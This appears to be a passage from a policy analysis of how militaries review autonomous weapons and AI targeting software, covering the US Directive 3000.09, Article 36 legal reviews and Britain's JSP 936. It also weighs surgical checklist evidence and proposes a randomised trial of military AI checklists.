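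Whether a weapon needs the review depends as much on how the service intends to use it as on what it can do. Some attack drones can either strike a target that the crew has picked or search an area for targets by themselves. A service would need the review if it intended to use both modes, but could skip it if it intended only to pick targets by hand. In the second case, commanders in the field would need specific approval before using the search mode. This relies heavily on a written promise, particularly if the crew can switch modes from a menu and the radio link has just failed.

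The service that wants a weapon normally makes the first judgement on whether the weapon is exempt. The service should record that judgement before development and again before use. A working group of officials can advise on doubtful cases, but only when a service asks.

### The two sets of criteria

Three officials must approve the weapon at each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff serve on both. The third is the under secretary for research before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding (putting the weapon into operational use).

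| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it. | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the real controls, doctrine and training. |
| Time and place | The weapon finishes its attacks within the intended limits, or else stops or asks an operator. | No separate criterion. |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use take account of the risk to them. | No separate criterion. |
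| Failure and interference | The design reduces the chance of failure and the harm it would do. | The protections are in place, and someone is watching for changes in setting, data and use. |
| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests, including enemy action. | The tests have taken place, and engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct it. |
| AI principles | There are plans to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. | The AI's use will be consistent with them. |
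| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review. | Lawyers have done a full review. |

The fielding review also covers whether operators can understand the controls and whether their training is adequate.

These criteria cover enemy action much better than the Australian checklist does. They require tests against an opponent who adapts, and the directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and false signals. Splitting the review in two also makes sense, because the officials can reject a design before it is built and later check whether the finished weapon matches it.

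The criteria contain no numbers, and the two gaps in the right-hand column are odd. Testers still have to consider unintended attacks, whose definition includes unacceptable harm to bystanders. But an official using only the fielding list would not have to say directly whether the finished weapon protects bystanders.

### Waivers, and how many reviews there have been

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and any of the reviewing officials can request a waiver. The directive does not define the phrase or limit how long a waiver lasts, and Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the policy's significant loopholes. Congress has since narrowed this power slightly by requiring the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

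No completed senior review is publicly known. In 2019, seven years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Human Rights Watch said that no weapon had been required to go through one. In 2023, the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons with DefenseScoop (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*). An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's briefing described the United States as "not known" to have lethal autonomous weapons. The March 2026 edition reports only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed or is developing any. Some members of Congress may know how many reviews have been completed, because the Pentagon must send Congress yearly reports on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029.

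CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, saw the fact that no organisation had even attempted the review as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding it is. It could equally mean that services found the procedure unclear or kept their weapons inside the exemptions. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense (2023) that the clearer procedure of 2023 was meant to give commanders and project managers a green light.

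A review can change weapon designs even if no weapon is ever submitted to it. To avoid needing three signatures, an engineer may design a weapon that keeps an operator in charge of choosing targets. Whether that makes the weapon safer depends on whether the operator has time to check the targets.

### The revision of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered in June that the directive be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. The Pentagon was still working on the update in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on The Washington Post. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is the best guide to the current rules. After changing the directive, the Pentagon has 30 days to tell the congressional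 defence committees what it changed and why.

A memo on a related subject may indicate the direction. On 28 September, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and that requests unanswered within 30 days go to the secretary's front office. Officials can also issue temporary approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk.

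The order treats delay as a risk, which is fair when drones are already flying over a base. But if officials must sign an explanation for a refusal and not for an approval, a busy official has a reason to approve. Requiring a short signed explanation for both would remove that bias and take little time.

### How an Article 36 review proceeds

Britain and Australia are parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds them. The United States is not a party, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of weapons. The treaty does not prescribe a method. A typical review goes roughly like this:

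1. Lawyers and engineers establish what the weapon does and how the force expects to use it.
2. The lawyers check whether a treaty bans that kind of weapon, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers.
3. They apply the general rules. A weapon must not by its nature cause needless suffering, and the force must be able to direct it at military targets and limit its effects.
4. They approve it, reject it or set conditions, such as no use in towns.

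The review deals with the weapon's expected use, and a commander still has to judge the lawfulness of each attack.

The general rules are difficult to apply to AI without test results from the setting where it will be used. If the desert classifier chose targets for an armed drone, a lawyer who knew how few of its flags would be correct in the city would very likely reject its use there. But the law sets no error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate, and a lawyer with only the desert score could not see the problem.

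### Why a late review can change so little

Suppose a drone has to hold fire when someone surrenders. Its camera is 1,000 pixels wide and covers a strip of ground 200 metres across, so each pixel covers 20 centimetres. A white cloth 60 centimetres wide is then three pixels across, which is too few for any software to reliably recognise a surrender.

A lawyer who raises this at the start can get a different lens. If the camera covers 40 metres, the cloth is 15 pixels across. The drone then needs five passes to search the same ground, and planners can allow for that when deciding how many drones to buy. A lawyer who first sees the drone after the factory has built 500 can only demand an expensive refit, forbid attacks on people, or reject the purchase. By then there is a contract and a unit waiting for delivery, so the most likely result is a condition in the manual.

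Repeated reviews would spread the legal work across the project. At the requirement stage, lawyers would list what the weapon must be able to recognise and when it must stop. During design, they would check that the sensors and training data allow this. They would also choose some of the trials and make the final decision after seeing the results. Both instruments already partly do this, since the American directive has a preliminary and a full legal review, and JSP 936 requires legal advice at the start of a project and at relevant stages afterwards.

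However, a lawyer who has helped to shape a weapon for three years may find it hard to reject, so someone else should sign the final review. Early advice can also be too general to help when the weapon is still only a concept, so it must lead to a specific requirement that engineers can build to, such as "recognise a white cloth at 500 metres".

The counter-drone memo shows the value of involving lawyers early. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department's announcement as reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. That is plenty of time for a lawyer who has followed the project from the start, but very little for someone new to it.

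### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who signs | Can it block a system? | Are the results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Any defence AI project, apart from low-risk everyday tools | Depends on the risk, from the project's own organisation up to ministers | Yes | One general report in 2025, with no results for individual systems |
| ATRACT checklist | The project's own choice | Nobody outside the team | No | The blank form is public |
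| Directive 3000.09, senior review | An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, before development and before fielding | Three senior officials each time, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver | Yes | No, but Congress receives yearly reports until 2029 |
| Article 36 review | A new weapon, means or method of warfare | Each state decides | Yes, if the state acts on the finding | The treaty does not require it |

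The last column makes it very hard to tell whether a power to refuse does any good. Even a published refusal rate would be ambiguous. If officials refused none of 40 projects, the teams may have fixed their faults beforehand, or the officials may have approved everything they were sent. It would be more informative to publish how many projects changed their design during the review, how many were approved with conditions, and how many had to stop later. Totals over several years would reveal little about any one weapon.

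### When software is arguably not a weapon

Software that ranks targets for a person to approve is the most important borderline case, because it can affect thousands of strikes. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to this software if it is separate from any weapon. If it is part of a weapon system, it is probably semi-autonomous, because the directive's definition of that term includes software that points out possible targets to operators or prioritizes selected ones. The testing rules then apply, but the senior review does not.

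CSIS wants software that selects targets to count as a weapon, but that classification matters less for the senior review than it seems, because the three officials don't have to review the software as long as an operator formally selects each target. On the published definitions, the target ranking in the Maven Smart System would probably not have needed their approval before the strike on the school in Minab, even if it had counted as a weapon.

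JSP 936 explicitly covers decision support, so British officials can rate the risk of a ranking tool without first deciding whether it is a weapon. They still have to know that the tool is being used. The policy exempts common productivity tools, such as an ordinary office chatbot, only while the risk is low. If a staff officer uses a chatbot to draft the legal case for a strike, that officer is the person least likely to report that the risk has increased.

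Article 36 could also cover more than weapons, since it applies to any new "means or method of warfare". A state could reasonably decide that using software to choose a thousand targets a day is a new method. A simple test for all three instruments would be whether a mistake in the software could change who gets attacked. If so, someone senior should have to approve the software, even if it only makes lists.

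### Systems updated after approval

Under Directive 3000.09, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. The directive does not define "substantially", and small changes add up. If a weapon wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless objects and each update raises that rate by a tenth, no single update looks serious, but after ten of them the rate is 5.2 per cent. Each new version therefore has to be compared with the approved version, as under the directive, rather than the previous one, which requires keeping the approved version and its tests.

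JSP 936 requires testers to check old behaviour as well as new after a model is updated, because learning to recognise a new vehicle may make the model worse at recognising ambulances.

Because the list includes enemy countermeasures, a weapon may fall outside its approval when the enemy introduces a new type of decoy, even if nobody on its own side has changed anything. In a war like Ukraine's, where drones and defences change within weeks, getting new signatures each time would be unworkable, and officials would probably grant very broad approvals or routine waivers instead.

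A more workable approach is to approve a set of limits and a test that every update has to pass. The three officials might allow any update that responds to jamming or decoys, as long as it attacks no protected object in 300 realistic, independent replayed missions. That is enough missions to support a limit of 1 per cent. The officials would have to review any change that added a new kind of target or moved the system from open country to a city. The testers would also have to replace some of the missions each time, because developers who see the same 300 often enough will build software that passes those and few others.

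## Surgical safety checklists: evidence on whether checklists work

The most direct way to test whether a military AI checklist works is to give it to some project teams and not to others, then compare the systems they build. None of the organisations behind the military checklists and reviews described so far appears to have published such a study. The closest are the cadets' experiment, which tested labels on a screen, and the American audit of ten projects, which had no comparison group.

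The evidence from surgery is much better. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist that an operating team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms who the patient is and where to cut, checks that any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and counts the needles and sponges. Everyone also gives their name and role.

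*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan et al., 2014) made the same comparison across 101 hospitals in the province. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland et al.) reported a randomised trial in Norway.

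| Study | Operations without the checklist | Operations with it | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 | 3,955 | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 | 106,370 | 3.86% → 3.82% (not significant) | 0.71% → 0.65% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 | 3,083 | 19.9% → 12.4% | 1.6% → 1.0% (not significant) |

The Norwegian death rates leave out operations in which the team skipped part of the checklist.

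### Eight hospitals, 2009

Each of the eight hospitals first collected data on its usual practice. A local investigator then learned of the hospital's weaknesses and introduced the checklist over a week to a month, using lectures, written materials or direct guidance. Complications fell by more than a third and deaths by nearly half. The WHO estimated that using the checklist worldwide could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and thousands of hospitals adopted it.

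It is hard to tell what caused the improvement. At one hospital, in a low- or middle-income country, the share of patients who got antibiotics correctly rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent. Most of those complications were infected wounds, so the antibiotics are a convincing explanation. Without this hospital, complications overall would have fallen from about 10 to 7 per cent.

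At another hospital, in a rich country, staff already completed all six tracked safety steps for 94 per cent of patients before the checklist was introduced, and that figure did not change. Complications still fell, from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Better teamwork could explain this, but so could something unrelated to the checklist, because a before-and-after study cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time.

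People also tend to work more carefully when they know they are being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that the improvement did not depend on whether an observer was in the room. This is some evidence against a Hawthorne effect, but it doesn't rule one out, because staff could know about the project without seeing an observer.

### Ontario, 2014

From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues took hospital records from three-month periods before and after each hospital introduced the checklist, leaving out the time immediately around the change.

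The fall in deaths was too small to distinguish from chance. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a rise of 3 per cent, which excludes a fall close to the near-halving reported in 2009. If the measured fall was real, about 64 fewer people died in the later period.

Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since 61 per cent went home the same day, compared with about 10 per cent in the 2009 study. This does not explain the difference in results, because deaths among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital also did not fall significantly, going from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent. The complication figures are less reliable because they come from administrative records, which can miss problems that someone reading the patient's chart would find.

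### The Norwegian trial

Haugen and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design. Five surgical specialties in two hospitals began without the checklist, and every three or four weeks one more started using it, in an order drawn by lot, until all five were using it. The researchers could then compare each specialty with its own earlier results and with specialties that had not yet started, which helps to separate the checklist's effect from general improvement over time.

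This is a stronger design than a simple before-and-after comparison, but five specialties are very few to randomise. Orthopaedics happened to go first, so it supplied 55 per cent of the operations with a complete checklist but only 33 per cent of those without one. Its patients also had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. After adjusting for specialty, age, illness and other differences, the researchers still found the odds of a complication were nearly twice as high without the checklist.

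The trial's headline complication rate is 11.5 per cent, lower than the figure in the table, because it includes only operations in which the team completed all three parts. Teams may skip parts when an operation is already going badly, so the 12.4 per cent for all operations after the checklist was introduced is a fairer figure. The two rates imply that about 15 per cent of patients had complications when the team used only some of the checklist or none of it. That is well below the 19.9 per cent before the checklist, so either partial use helped or something else had improved too.

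*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticises the imbalance between the Norwegian groups. It also describes a trial in India that randomised 700 individual patients. Deaths, bleeding and wound problems fell, but the total complication rate did not. The surgical teams knew which group each patient was in and could easily have carried good habits from one group to the other.

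### Newer reviews

According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, the same review found fewer complications in poorer settings but no clear benefit in developed countries. The Norwegian trial and later evidence from Scotland are exceptions.

*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review from October 2024, includes a study of all admissions to Scotland's acute hospitals between 2000 and 2014. The checklist's introduction was associated with a 36.6 per cent relative fall in deaths after surgery. Death rates did not improve similarly among patients who had no surgery, so a general trend in Scottish hospitals is a less likely explanation. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the checklist alone.

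*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) covers 300 studies and more than seven million operations. Only 38 per cent of the studies described how teams completed the checklist. In those studies, the benefit was clearer for communication, understanding of the case and safety culture than for complications and deaths.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that many teams tick the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario hospitals reported at least 98 per cent compliance after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* draws on an editorial in which Leape, a Harvard researcher, doubted such figures.

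Medical records can overstate how much of the checklist surgical teams complete. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. The records listed 89 per cent of the checklist items as done, but the videos showed teams doing only 47 per cent. The final check did not take place in nine operations, but the records showed it missing in only about three. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so they would have missed silent checks. However, the checklist is meant to be spoken, partly so that a colleague can object.

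*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026), a study of 212 operations on blood vessels by a Belgian team, found almost the same gap. Teams reported completing 95.5 per cent of items in the pause before the first cut but completed 46.8 per cent. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the pause.

Box-ticking probably does not explain the whole difference between the 2009 and Ontario results. If Ontario's teams did half of what they reported, and doing half a checklist brought half the benefit, complications should have fallen by about 18 per cent, half the fall seen in 2009. Ontario's data rule out a fall of more than about 10 per cent.

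Completing half of a checklist might give much less than half the benefit. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where deaths fell only among patients whose teams had completed the entire list, although those patients were probably at lower risk to begin with. The Norwegian figures, however, suggest that partial use helps.

Training may explain more of the difference in results. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 had an educational programme or special effort, but the province did not require formal team training. Apart from the 2009 study, the research that Urbach and colleagues reviewed found a large effect only where hospitals combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer one that followed the patient from admission to discharge. These hospitals changed how people worked together, which may have mattered more than the checklist itself.

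The early studies probably also overstated the benefit. Thousands of hospitals have adopted a checklist, some would have improved by chance, and hospitals that improved are more likely to publish their results.

A checklist most likely helps when a team often misses important steps and takes the list seriously. Requiring hospitals to report checklist use probably adds little by itself. Hospitals can also repair a neglected checklist. AHRQ PSNet's *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist* describes two academic hospitals that redesigned and reintroduced theirs. Completion improved, and an exploratory analysis suggested that patients did better too.

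### What carries over to military AI

A surgical team may use its checklist several times a day and often learns within days how the patient did, while a project team may complete a military AI form once in several years. The project team may never hear how the system performed, because the records are secret. If a strike goes wrong, the cause might be the software, the operator, an outdated database or an enemy decoy.

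Most surgical checklist items remind people to do something they already know how to do, such as giving antibiotics on time. A question about operating context on a military AI checklist may instead require a team to find out something nobody knows yet, such as how the desert classifier performs in a city. Reading that question aloud does not help much unless someone then runs a test.

The surgical evidence therefore applies best to the short lists that a crew runs through before each mission. The crew of the convoy's scout drones could confirm aloud that today's road is inside the approved area, that nobody has switched off a safety limit, and that everyone knows who can ground the drones. This would take a minute, and the crew would often see the results the same day. The surgical studies are weak evidence for or against long approval forms.

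In both surgery and military AI, a checklist item is most valuable when it leads to an action known to work, as the antibiotics item did. Someone other than the person filling in the form has to check what people actually did, since surgical records were wrong about roughly half of the items. A drone's software log could be used for this check, as video was in the operating room, at least for items such as the safety limits.

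Senior people also have to take part. If a commander dismisses the list, the crew will soon learn to tick it in silence, and experienced officers may be as likely to dismiss it as experienced surgeons. Turley and Brindle (2026), in *Mining the Gap*, add that hospitals should fit the list to the setting, because teams stop using lists that don't match their work. A military unit should be able to do the same, as long as it records what it removes.

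### Studies of software developers

Research on developers is closer to the subject but rarely measures what they go on to build. In 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues presented 63 students and 105 professional developers with 11 ethical scenarios from software work. Telling participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had no observed effect on their choices. This suggests that documents people only have to read may not change their decisions, but it is much weaker evidence against a checklist that requires a test result.

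In 2020, Michael Madaio and colleagues designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They concluded that it could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of people already raising problems. They also warned that people may misuse a checklist that does not fit their needs. They recorded what practitioners wanted and feared, but did not test whether the finished checklist made any system fairer.

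*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 later studies, which used methods such as interviews, surveys and workshops. These methods are good for learning why people skip a process, but much less suited to measuring whether it prevents harm.

Several recent studies tested impact assessments, in which a team writes down whom an AI system might hurt and how:

- *Privy* (2025) randomly assigned 24 practitioners to write privacy assessments with either an AI tool or a template. Thirteen experts then rated the reports without knowing which tool the writer had used. This is a good way to judge reports fairly, but nobody worked without a tool, so the study can't show whether having one is better than having none.
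- *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) used workshops with people who worked in law or AI engineering. The researchers scored the ideas for qualities such as plausibility, novelty and severity. A risk can score well on all three and never occur.
- *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested a card that explains an AI system's risks and benefits on 235 people, and found that it had advantages even for those who already knew about impact assessments.
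- *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) tested a guide for classifying systems under the European Union's AI Act. In one phase, at least two evaluators watched 11 practitioners use it, and in another people worked alone. Testing both ways is sensible, given how much being watched may have mattered in surgery.

These studies measure how good an assessment is, or how well people use and understand it, but not whether it leads to a better system.

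### A trial that an armed force could run

Counting deaths would not be practical. Suppose a checklist halved the rate of wrongful strikes from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Researchers would need about 47,000 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than three times as many as the American campaign in Iran carried out in 38 days.

Counting faults in the systems is much easier. A defence ministry could recruit 56 teams from its laboratories, contractors and military colleges, and give them six weeks to complete the same task with the same data. The task might be to build software that spots vehicles ahead of a convoy, using pictures taken mostly in open desert.

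Half of the teams, chosen at random, would use the checklist. The others would follow their usual practice but get the same number of extra hours to check their work however they liked. Otherwise, if the checklist teams did better, the reason might be the extra time rather than the checklist's questions.

Testers who did not know which teams had used the checklist would then put every system through the same hidden trials, with conditions such as a city, a field of decoys, a lost radio link and an overloaded operator. Someone who had never seen the checklist should choose the trials, so that they do not just repeat its questions. The testers would count serious faults. They would also count how many real vehicles each system found, because a team could avoid false alarms by building software that hardly ever raises any alarm.

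The number of teams a trial needs depends on a guess about its results. If usual practice leaves an average of ten faults, with a standard deviation of four, and the checklist would remove three of them, the trial needs about 28 teams in each group (2 × 2.8² × (4 ÷ 3)²). The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits the risk of a false positive to 5 per cent, and 0.84, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect.

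The trial could also measure operators' errors. Suppose operators make the wrong decision 8 per cent of the time with systems from the usual-practice teams and 5 per cent with systems from the checklist teams. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is:

2.8² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,060

Decisions by the same person are not independent, because an operator who is careless once is likely to be careless again. The usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of decisions each person makes and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's decisions) to 1 (identical). The table uses a ρ of 0.05.

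| Decisions by each operator | Decisions needed in each group | Operators needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| 20 | 2,070 | 104 |
| 100 | 6,310 | 64 |

The trial would need fewer operators if each made more decisions, but never fewer than 53 in each group (1,060 × 0.05).

The same problem applies to teams, because everyone who uses a team's software shares its flaws. If decisions made with the same system are also correlated at 0.05, 28 teams can provide the equivalent of at most 560 independent decisions (28 ÷ 0.05), however many are recorded. That is just enough to detect a fall from 8 to 4 per cent, but not from 8 to 5 per cent. The number of faults should therefore be the trial's main result, with operators' errors as supporting evidence.

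A small pilot would help replace these guesses with measurements. MedPath's *Reducing Deaths After Surgery in Low- and Middle-income Countries* describes a similar pilot for another surgical checklist, meant to test whether hospitals can deliver the checklist as intended and how quickly they can recruit patients, and to help set the size of the full trial. A military pilot with six or eight teams could also show whether the hidden trials are so easy that every system passes.

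Teams in a six-week exercise may take the checklist more seriously than teams on a real project that is running late. A ministry that has already decided to require a checklist could test it on real projects at little extra cost by copying the Norwegian design. It would randomise the order in which its commands start using the checklist, and testers who don't know which systems went through it would examine a sample from each command before and after. Every command would eventually get the checklist. Ontario could have randomised the order in which its hospitals adopted their checklists, because they started at different times over more than two years, but it did not.
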